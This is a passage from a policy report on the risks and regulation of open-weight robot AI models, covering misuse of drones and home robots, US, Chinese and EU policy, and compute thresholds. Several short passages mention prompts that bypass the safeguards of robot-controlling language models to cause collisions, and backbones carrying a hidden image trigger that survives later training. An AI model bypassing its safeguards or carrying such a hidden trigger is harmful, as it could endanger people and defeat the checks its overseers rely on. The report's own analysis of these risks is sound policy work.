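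In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who take over other people's robots. They call this an insider threat because the robot is already in the home or factory. They consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones because a hijacked humanoid could do far more damage than a hijacked vacuum cleaner. In their worst case, a hostile state hijacks robots in large numbers using artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

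Their analysis covers hacking but not open weights. If every robot of one type depends on a single company's server, an attacker who breaks into the server might reach them all. Robots that run downloaded models don't need a central server, though they can still share flaws.

### Six steps for judging a release

A list of possible harms does not show how much a particular release adds to them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for judging this marginal risk:

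1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A simple formula shows what to look for in the fourth step. The expected harm per year is

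R = N × p × h

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The marginal risk is R with the release minus R without it. Suppose that people make 100 attempts a year and 10% succeed. If a release raises these figures to 110 attempts and 11%, the number of successes rises from 10 to 12.1. Two increases of a tenth have together added 21%.

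Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two misuses of general-purpose models. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. They made the software judgement in February 2024 and assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, so it would need to be repeated for the models of 2026.

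They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. None of the six is enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk, though being incomplete does not make them wrong.

The result depends on whether a developer compares an open release with having no such model or with offering the same model as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that people can use prompts to bypass the safeguards of language models that control robots, which could let an attacker order a deliberate collision. The procedure also leaves out the benefits of a release and any dangers nobody has thought of yet, so it is not enough on its own for deciding whether to publish.

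### An improvised armed drone

How much a free model helps in building a drone depends on who is building it. A lone attacker may lack the engineers and in-house data that a state has, and so has more to gain from the model but is less able to adapt it.

The existing risk is high, as the Islamic State's drones show, and narrow software far simpler than a robot foundation model can already choose a target. *Blitzkrieg*, a post on the blog elmerdata, summarises an August 2026 New York Times report on Russian drones in Ukraine. People had sent one drone toward a general location, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that it then selected an object to strike because its software had learned to recognise objects of that type. The drone hit an apartment building on the way, and three people died.

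Existing defences include controls on explosives, radio jamming and the American requirement that drones broadcast their identity and location, which an attacker can ignore.

The evidence suggests that open robot models currently add little to the threat from drones. Models that control robot arms have not been trained to fly. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* finds that general-purpose AI cannot yet match human drone operators, because small models are too narrow and large ones too slow for many tasks. For example, π0 takes 246 milliseconds to generate each action chunk on a Jetson AGX Thor. In that time, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel almost four metres.

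Hugging Face's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) argues that new controls belong where people have to obtain something physical. Nobody can download motors, batteries or a factory, and some parts take months to arrive. The essay bases this approach on biology, where companies that make DNA to order screen the sequences customers request.

This argument is good for humanoids but weaker for small drones, whose parts are cheap and widely available. Governments also struggle to control the onboard computers. GovAI reports that developers in Russia and China use Nvidia's Jetsons, and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that Western technology remains decisive for Russia's drones despite sanctions. Controlling explosives would probably work better than controlling chips,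 since explosives have fewer civilian buyers.

The low estimate assumes that capable models remain too large and slow for small drones. GovAI expects models as capable as today's best to fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest, though the models would also have to become faster and more reliable in flight. Anyone who relies on the estimate would therefore need to redo it at least once a year.

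### A household robot used for spying

A home robot could be used for spying by someone who lives in the house, a hacker, or the company that supplies the robot. Perlo and colleagues point out that a mobile robot can record things that a fixed camera or microphone would miss. Someone with access to its data could follow a person's movements all day.

Jealous partners, hackers and companies already have other ways to spy. A partner can hide a cheap camera, which attracts less attention than a robot. Hackers and companies can collect data through phones, smart speakers and the robot's other software. European and British data protection law requires companies to document what they collect and why. That requirement does little to stop a partner, though laws against stalking may help.

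An open-weight model adds some risk for the partner. A model that understands images could search weeks of recordings for one visitor, and no developer would see the requests. A company hosting the model could see them but might not recognise them as spying, because a daughter checking on her elderly father could make the same request. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same difficulty with hosted models that search for software flaws, since attackers and defenders both need to find those flaws.

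Releasing an open model reduces the risk of spying by the company, because the model can run on the robot and the owner can keep the video at home. How much the release changes the risk of spying by a hacker depends mostly on the robot's other software. The same release can therefore increase one kind of spying and reduce another, which a single figure for "privacy risk" would not show.

Robot makers could reduce all three risks by leaving out sensors the job doesn't require, as Vermeer and colleagues recommend. A robot that folds towels needs cameras but could work without a microphone. These conclusions assume that the person being watched doesn't control the robot. Someone who lives alone with it and can inspect its connections is much better protected than a guest or an elderly parent.

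### What is known about actual misuse

The clearest evidence of military use concerns general-purpose open-weight models. CSIS reports that Russia builds practical applications on these models instead of trying to train large models from scratch. It uses Western models such as Llama and Mistral, and Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

GovAI explains why military developers would want open weights. The leading American companies' safeguards get in the way when developers use their models to write code for military autonomy. Developers also can't fine-tune these models on military data or run them without a connection to a data centre. An open-weight model removes these obstacles, so it adds risk compared with hosted models. It adds less risk compared with other open-weight models, since a developer who lost access to Llama could use Qwen.

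Tucker (2026), in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, also reports that Russia uses American AI. American companies offer both open-weight and hosted models, so knowing that a model is American doesn't show whether publishing weights enabled this use.

These cases do not show anyone using a VLA or a world action model as a weapon. Such use may have gone unreported, especially in a war. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that a committee of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society could record real cases of misuse, including the technology, place and purpose. Without such a record, a lack of reports could mean that misuse is rare or that nobody has looked for it.

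The United Nations has started to study the wider problem. In August 2025, its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, a project on how malicious groups could obtain AI and whether arms-control methods would help. In November 2026, Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* found that policy still had not kept pace with the spread of open-source AI among such groups.

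### How small risks add up

A series of releases can be dangerous even if no single release adds much risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound into a substantial one. Suppose each new model raises the yearly number of harmful incidents by 3% over the previous level. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the number would double after 24 releases.

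Developers usually compare a new model with those already available, which makes it easy to miss how risk adds up across releases. Once π0.5 is public, the developer of a similar model can say that attackers already have one, and so can the developer after that. To track the total increase, developers could also compare every new model with the tools people had at a fixed date, such as January 2025.

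This argument has limits, because benefits also accumulate and defenders can use the new models. Not every release increases the risk, since a robot model that folds towels slightly better than the last one gives an attacker almost nothing. It is most important to examine releases that remove an obstacle, such as the first open model that can control an unfamiliar machine without new demonstrations.

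In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight general-purpose models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If robot models follow the same pattern, developers and governments may have some months to prepare after an ability appears in a hosted model and before anyone can download it.

### Remedies for robotics

Righetti and Boulanin propose four remedies, starting with education. They want lecturers to raise dual use in ordinary robotics courses, for example when students design a system for a particular job, because most technical universities don't teach roboticists about it. This would cost little and need no international agreement, but it would affect only people who want to avoid causing harm.

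The second is risk assessment before publication. Funders could require it, and journals could review it along with the rest of a paper. One tool is a grid that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. An unlikely disaster scores 1 × 3 = 3, the same as a frequent nuisance. In Righetti and Boulanin's example, the grid labels a score of 3 as medium, but the key below it lists 3 as low, a rating that might require no action. A laboratory would have to resolve this discrepancy before using the grid, since people worry most about rare but severe misuse of robots.

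Their third remedy is to control access to high-risk material. A website could require people to prove their identity and state what they plan to do before they download certain code or data, as companies that make genes already do with their customers. Low-risk work would stay freely available, and mainstream websites would refuse to host the most dangerous work.

Critics object that such gates favour large companies and slow research. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that licensing and liability rules would probably disproportionately harm developers of open models, and that some controls work better further downstream. Hugging Face adds in its essay that secrecy mainly constrains researchers, regulators and independent testers, while bad actors don't wait for permission. Hugging Face makes money from open sharing, but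 the concern is reasonable. Binh Pham won his hackathon ten days after Ai2 released MolmoAct 2, and a two-week approval process would have kept him from using it. Righetti and Boulanin themselves acknowledge that companies or governments could use gates as an excuse to close their research.

Gates around weights also leak. If each of n approved users has a probability q of passing on a copy, the chance that at least one does so is

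P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 users independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a model's weights, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Meta restricted access to its first Llama model in 2023, but the weights effectively became public anyway. Restricting access can still stop casual users and leave a record of who had access, so it makes most sense for a small amount of clearly dangerous material, such as software that selects people as targets.

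It is harder to assign a risk level to a general robot model, because the level depends on what the model is for and it can serve many purposes. A website would need to restrict access to nearly all such models if it classified them by their worst possible use, but to almost none if it classified them by their intended use.

Vermeer and colleagues would place controls on robots rather than on publication. They want makers to design for safety first and then meet security requirements, with laws and bans covering the remaining risks. They also want a robot to have no more strength, speed or computing power than its job requires. But the abilities that make a robot dangerous often also make it useful, and they find few if any restrictions that would have no drawbacks if the danger never appeared.

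### Promises not to arm robots

The fourth remedy is for roboticists to agree on uses to rule out altogether. Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, Clearpath Robotics, ANYbotics and Open Robotics have signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots and called for regulation. Boston Dynamics also forbids its customers to arm its robots. Vermeer and colleagues go further and propose a legal ban on making or selling armed, highly capable general-purpose robots for civilian use.

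A voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it. Open Robotics, which has long maintained ROS, signed the letter, but it can't take back the copies of ROS that military developers use. A robot maker has more power, because it can refuse to sell to a customer or stop sending software updates.

SIPRI (2025) describes responsible innovation as a collective action problem that requires governments to coordinate internationally. A laboratory that holds back a risky model bears the disadvantages alone, and its restraint achieves little if another laboratory publishes a similar model. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and agreed on some general principles in 2019, but they remain divided over what to prohibit. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, reports that the talks expanded from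 Geneva to New York in 2025.

Righetti and Boulanin also suggest banning certain uses in open-source licences, so that a developer could sue or blacklist people who break the terms. Nvidia's switch to a licence without ethics terms goes in the opposite direction. An armed group would ignore such terms, but they could matter to a company that sells armed robots openly, because it could lose customers and assets in a lawsuit.

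## The policy debate over open weights

Licences and promises bind only the people who accept them, so both supporters and critics of open weights have turned to governments. Their dispute sharpened in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced the language model Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), independent measurements put K3 within one generation of the best American models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models.

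The debate is mostly about hacking, biological weapons and dependence on a rival country. It matters for robots because many robot models are built on general-purpose models, so rules written for general-purpose models can also affect robots.

### The case for openness

On 24 July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, published a joint statement against restricting open weights (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). The version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google and Amazon, which had since joined.

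The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let a small company build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. They say its customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid being tied to one supplier, and that competition spreads from models to chips, cloud computing and applications.

The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that closed models can fail too, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that cybersecurity defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

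Many supporters of open-weight models would profit from their wider use. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that it could raise sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. This financial interest is a reason to check the supporters' claims about safety, but it does not make those claims wrong.

OpenAI signed, although two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as an opponent of open models. OpenAI told Axios that it saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, which it did not describe. Signing is consistent with that statement if OpenAI opposes a ban but still wants conditions on release. Anthropic is not among the signatories.

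In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It said that companies in many industries already benefit from them, for example through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### The case for conditions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers lose control of them. Axios points out that supporters value this loss of control because no single company can then decide who uses a model.

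Some critics accept open release under certain conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes replacing the simple choice between open and closed models with tiers, in which a developer may release a model more openly as it demonstrates that the model is safe. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has published a similar plan. SmarterX describes it as starting with access over a monitored network and widening to a full release of the weights when the evidence supports it.

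A tiered system has the advantage of requiring a decision before a model's weights are released, since nobody can undo the release. But the evidence for that decision is weak, because it depends on tests of deliberately modified versions of the model, which few developers reported running in 2025.

### The case against dependence on China

Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies used the models to help customers, write code and take inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

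In a joint report of 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and a partner committee compare Chinese models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think a model could be harder to remove, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

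The committees put only part of the blame on the companies. They found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the report, says the committees also examined whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

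Sharma thinks the comparison with Huawei fails for the weights themselves, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, run them on any suitable machine and keep them forever. The comparison works better for the products and services around them, since a country that adopts a Chinese model may also adopt Chinese chips, cloud services and training courses, and it will want the next version. Sharma still considers this dependence shallow as long as a user could retrain on an American model within a few months. By that standard, a robot builder who has kept the training demonstrations is not very dependent either.

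### Why China supports open release

President Xi Jinping urged other countries in July to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. The Atlantic Council reports that Xi linked openness to AI's move from the digital world into the physical one, where China's factories and robot makers are strongest. The speech is one of the few times a government has connected open models with machines. The day before the speech, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which is meant to help developing countries obtain AI.

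Open release also suits a country short of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, telling investors that China has 5% of America's computing power. If Chinese companies publish their models, developers elsewhere help improve them, and Chinese chip makers can tune their hardware to models that many people use. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run the models offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off.

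This support has limits. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld at least one of its best Qwen models. Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one version at a court's round table in May. Under his proposal, developers would register ordinary open models with a regulator. Advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. None of this is law yet. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, judges that state support has played a substantial role in China's open models but that nobody can be sure it will continue.

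An engineer at Zhipu (also called Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computers to run them at a dangerous scale. That reasoning does not apply to the many robot models that run on a single graphics card.

### What a ban could stop

A ban could forbid American companies from publishing weights, people in the United States from using certain models, or both. The government could enforce it against a developer before release, a website that offers the files, or a company that sells a product containing the model. Enforcing it against someone who already has a copy would be hard, because running a model on a private computer leaves nothing for an inspector to see.

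In *Where the Weight Lies*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026) treat the problem as one of balancing competing concerns. They ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect countries' control over their own technology. Sharma's separate article is more definite. It says that a ban on downloads may be unlawful, and that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. For example, the defence budget law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma would allow lists of products that the government will not buy, and inspections that treat open and closed models alike.

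A ban on publishing could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case they are. Weights are hard to classify because they are published information, like books, but nobody can read an argument or an instruction in them.

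Even a lawful ban might do little good. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if American developers stopped publishing open-weight models, people elsewhere would download Chinese ones, and the United States would lose its chance to spread safer models. Just Security, a website on law and national security, makes the same argument about governments, universities and startups that cannot afford to depend on expensive closed systems. This objection is very strong against a ban on American releases, but weaker against a ban on Chinese models in American products, which would leave American developers free to publish.

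### Export controls and where they work

An export control requires a company to get a licence before sending a product or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Its rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) but exempted every model with published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption because it left most open development outside the controls. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

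On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that officials were worried about a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the requirement nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

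In that episode, one letter stopped a hosted model worldwide, which no letter could do to weights that people had already downloaded. But the day after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to run on their own hardware, so users who had lost access to Anthropic's models could switch to a weaker model that they could keep permanently.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, Lawfare, 2026) concludes that controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Training chips are an obvious candidate, since developers need many of them and must get them from sellers.

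Adding a company to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to it, is a less promising way to stop it from publishing model weights. The House committees say that Zhipu is on the list and that its newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks by itself. The listing may have slowed Zhipu by making chips harder to buy, but it did not prevent the release.

### Testing or licensing by capability

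Under a capability-based licence, a developer would need permission to publish a model that could do something dangerous, such as help design a pathogen. The regulator would test the model, or check the developer's tests, before the first upload, because refusing permission after that would be less effective.

Before the present dispute, the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended criteria for deciding which models the government should arrange to test before developers release the weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes requiring safety testing for all models, whatever country they come from. A related article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers should have the same duty as everyone else to reduce foreseeable risks.

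The Trump administration's review of advanced AI models before release applies only to closed models, according to Forkast. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption for open models. It argues that people will modify an open model in thousands of ways, so a government test of the original could be out of date within days and still give users false confidence. It also argues that small developers, unlike large companies, cannot afford months of legal work.

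The concern about small developers is serious, but a threshold that exempts most models would address much of it. The concern about modified versions supports better tests as much as it supports having no tests. A regulator could test a deliberately modified version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though someone might later find a more dangerous modification.

An American licensing requirement could apply to companies that sell access to a foreign model in the United States, but it would not bind a developer in Beijing. China could adopt its own test, as some Chinese scholars want. Huang Li, for example, has proposed banning developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

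### Naming a model's origin

A disclosure rule would make companies say which model a product contains and who developed it. The House committees grouped some recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running", and Cheung and Wang note that people in Washington were discussing country-of-origin labels by July.

A regulator would enforce such a rule when a company sells a product, because the company has an address, contracts and engineers who know what they downloaded. The rule would work even after the weights are public. It would not prevent misuse by itself, but it would let buyers avoid a model and let owners find out whether a newly discovered fault affects their machines.

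The difficult part is deciding how far back a label should trace a model's origins. A model may be built on another that was built on a third, and each developer may have changed only part of it. A label that shows only the last developer will often be misleading, but a small company may not know every earlier model it would have to list. A workable rule would probably require each developer to pass on what it knows to the next.

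### Safe harbours and public money

The other two instruments pay or protect developers in return for publishing, so they need no power over people who already have copies.

American AI laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, such as foreign companies copying their models. Without this protection, competitors that share information risk a lawsuit. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose protecting laboratories that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular. Many companies could host the models, and competition among them would push prices down towards the cost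 of computing.

Congress could enforce this bargain by withdrawing the protection from a laboratory that stopped publishing. But a laboratory that values secrecy more than cooperation could decline the offer. A schedule also puts pressure on evaluators, since a failed test would delay a release the public expects.

Hedlin would rather have the government set targets for performance and safety and promise to pay developers whose open-weight models meet them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Investors hesitate to fund a developer that gives its product away, and a guaranteed buyer might reassure them. Hedlin also wants agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models where they need to adapt a model or run it themselves, and suggests that closed laboratories should sell other developers the right to train on their models' output.

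Hedlin estimates that the promise would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars. That is several times the roughly $5 billion cost of removing Chinese telephone equipment, so avoiding a similar removal would not by itself justify the cost. The case for the promise depends on wider benefits, such as safer models spreading to other countries, which are much harder to measure.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models, partly by identifying the obstacles companies face. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill would also publicise the risks of Chinese models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

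### What is law in the United States

Most of the American measures are proposals, and the one in force that singles out a developer of open weights concerns government computers.

| Measure | Status | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Defence budget law of December 2025 | Law | Removes DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems |
| Export rule on weights of January 2025 | Withdrawn before it took effect | Would have exempted published weights |
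| Export order to Anthropic of June 2026 | Lifted | None, since it covered hosted models |
| Federal review before release | Administration policy | Exempts open-weight models |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Bill, passed by a House subcommittee | Would promote American open models |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bill, approved by a House committee in April | Would act against foreign copying of closed American models |
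| Sanctions on Moonshot and liability for hosting Chinese models | Under discussion in September | Would make Chinese models harder to offer in the United States |
| Antitrust safe harbour tied to open releases | Think-tank proposal | Would reward regular American releases |

According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), a bill with the same purpose as the Open-Source AI Leadership Act is still in committee. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) shows no full House vote on that bill. If Congress does not pass the two bills before its term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

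### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Articles 53 and 54 waive some of these duties for open models. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information on its design and use.

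The waiver ends when a model presents "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
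|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Waived | Required |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Waived | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Waived | Required |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and tampering | Not required | Required |

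These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Some downloadable models don't qualify, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require special permission once a company has a certain number of users. The Llama 2 licence would probably be excluded because it sets such a limit at 700 million monthly users.

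The Act lets developers publish models with systemic risk, but it requires them to keep reducing that risk throughout the model's life, which is hard for copies they don't control. In practice, they would have to do most of the risk reduction before release, as supporters of tiered release want.

### Why thresholds miss robot models

The participants in this debate have written little about robots, so one has to infer what their proposals would mean for them. The clearest inference concerns thresholds based on computing. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

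C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so C is about 8.4 × 10²². OpenVLA's robot pretraining then took 21,500 hours on A100 chips, each of which performs at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This adds no more than 2.4 × 10²². Apart from its image networks, OpenVLA therefore took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly a ninetieth of the European threshold and a nine-hundredth of the one in the withdrawn American rule.

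Later models have trained on more data, but a backbone with 4 billion weights would need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. That is over 200 times as many as Llama 2 used. Larger world action models could come closer, because video contains a lot of data.

Many robot models may fall outside the European rules for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. OpenVLA's training took close to that many operations, but the model produces only movements. A world action model that generates video from a written instruction is more likely to count as general-purpose.

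The guidelines are even less likely to affect builders who fine-tune a model. They normally treat someone who modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. OpenVLA's robot pretraining took about 12% of the chip time that Llama 2 had needed, and fine-tuning OpenVLA for one task takes less than 0.01%.

A threshold based on capability could work better, but only if regulators test the right capability. Testing whether a model can help with a pathogen doesn't show whether it can steer an unfamiliar drone towards a person. Regulators could instead measure how many new demonstrations a model needs to control a machine it was not trained on. A threshold that misses open robot models does little harm as long as the marginal risk from them is low. It would do much more harm if a small model could fly many kinds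 of drone without further training.

### How a rule on Chinese models could reach robots

A rule based on origin would apply to models of any size, so it could affect small robot models that fall below every computing threshold. Which models it affects would depend on whether it covers only the last developer or the backbone as well.

| Robot model | Last developer | Backbone | Covered by a rule on Chinese developers | Covered if the rule includes backbones |
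|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Xiaomi, China | Alibaba's Qwen3-VL | Yes | Yes |
| GR00T N1.7 | Nvidia, United States | Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, based on Qwen3-VL | No | Yes |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence, United States | Google's PaliGemma | No | No |
| OpenVLA | University-led group | Meta's Llama 2 | No | No |

GR00T N1.7 is a difficult case because it is an American company's main robot model, but its weights began at Alibaba. A narrow rule would leave an American humanoid running on those weights, while a broad one would affect the model and every robot maker that has fine-tuned it and tested the result.

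How much it matters that a robot uses a Chinese backbone depends on the risk in question. A model that runs on the robot does not send data to Beijing by itself, and political censorship hardly affects physical tasks such as folding towels. Hidden behaviour is a better reason for concern. If someone had trained a backbone to react to a certain image, later robot training might not remove the reaction, and a builder who did not know the image would be unlikely to discover the reaction in tests. This risk applies to backbones from any country, which supports MacCarthy's preference for testing all models.

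The hosting order the administration was considering might affect robot builders sooner than a ban would. If "hosting" meant only running a model for customers over a network, the order would not affect builders who download the weights. If it also meant offering the files for download, Hugging Face would have to decide whether to keep Qwen, RynnBrain and Xiaomi's models on its site. If it removed them, builders could still get them from China, but many might suddenly lose their usual source.

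### What the other proposals would give robot builders

The July statement supports what robot builders already do. Its signatories include Nvidia, Hugging Face, Runway and Black Forest Labs, which have all published robot models. The statement's economic argument applies well to robotics, where small specialised models are the norm. Its security argument is weaker for robots. A company can use a capable model to find and repair flaws in its own software before an attacker does, but owning a robot model does not protect anyone from an armed drone. The better safety argument for open robot models is that outsiders can examine them and find their faults.

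Tiered release would be hard to apply, because a developer can demonstrate a model's safety only on particular machines. Testing a model on a small table-top arm tells the developer little about its safety on a humanoid. A developer could publish weights for the machines it has tested and describe the rest as untested, but it could not stop anyone from adapting the model to a stronger machine.

The Manhattan Institute's trade would help robotics mainly by providing backbones for robot models. The laboratories that want antitrust protection make large general-purpose models, which few robots could run onboard. A release schedule that included small models for images and text would help Nvidia and its customers more, by giving them an American replacement for Qwen.

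Public money could help more directly. The July statement calls for shared datasets and testing tools, which are scarcer in robotics than in language modelling. A government could pay for demonstrations on several common machines and for an independent laboratory to test models on those machines, without having to decide who may publish weights.

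## Laws that apply to the finished robot

Governments have more power over robots than over published weights. Someone has to import or sell a robot, and officials can stop the shipment or fine the seller regardless of which model the robot runs. The same rules determine which machines a small team can buy and what it has to prove before selling one.

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import or sell them, and equipment on the list cannot get it. A robot is exempt from the ban only if the Department of War (the Pentagon) grants it a Conditional Approval (FCC, 2026).

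### What the American ban covers

The ban applies to new models, not to every newly built robot. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), companies can keep importing and selling models the agency has already authorised, and owners can keep the robots they have. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that a robot already in a warehouse on 28 July is not exempt if its model had not yet been authorised.

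The law firm Wiley gives the full definition in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). A covered robot moves on the ground, operates at a distance from its human supervisor, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any docking station. It also has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement or data collection. Humanoids, robot dogs, and many delivery and household robots fit this description. Warehouse vehicles that follow fixed paths may also fit it, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. The definition excludes cars, medical robots, and fixed industrial arms. It also excludes drones, which have had their own entry on the list since December 2025.

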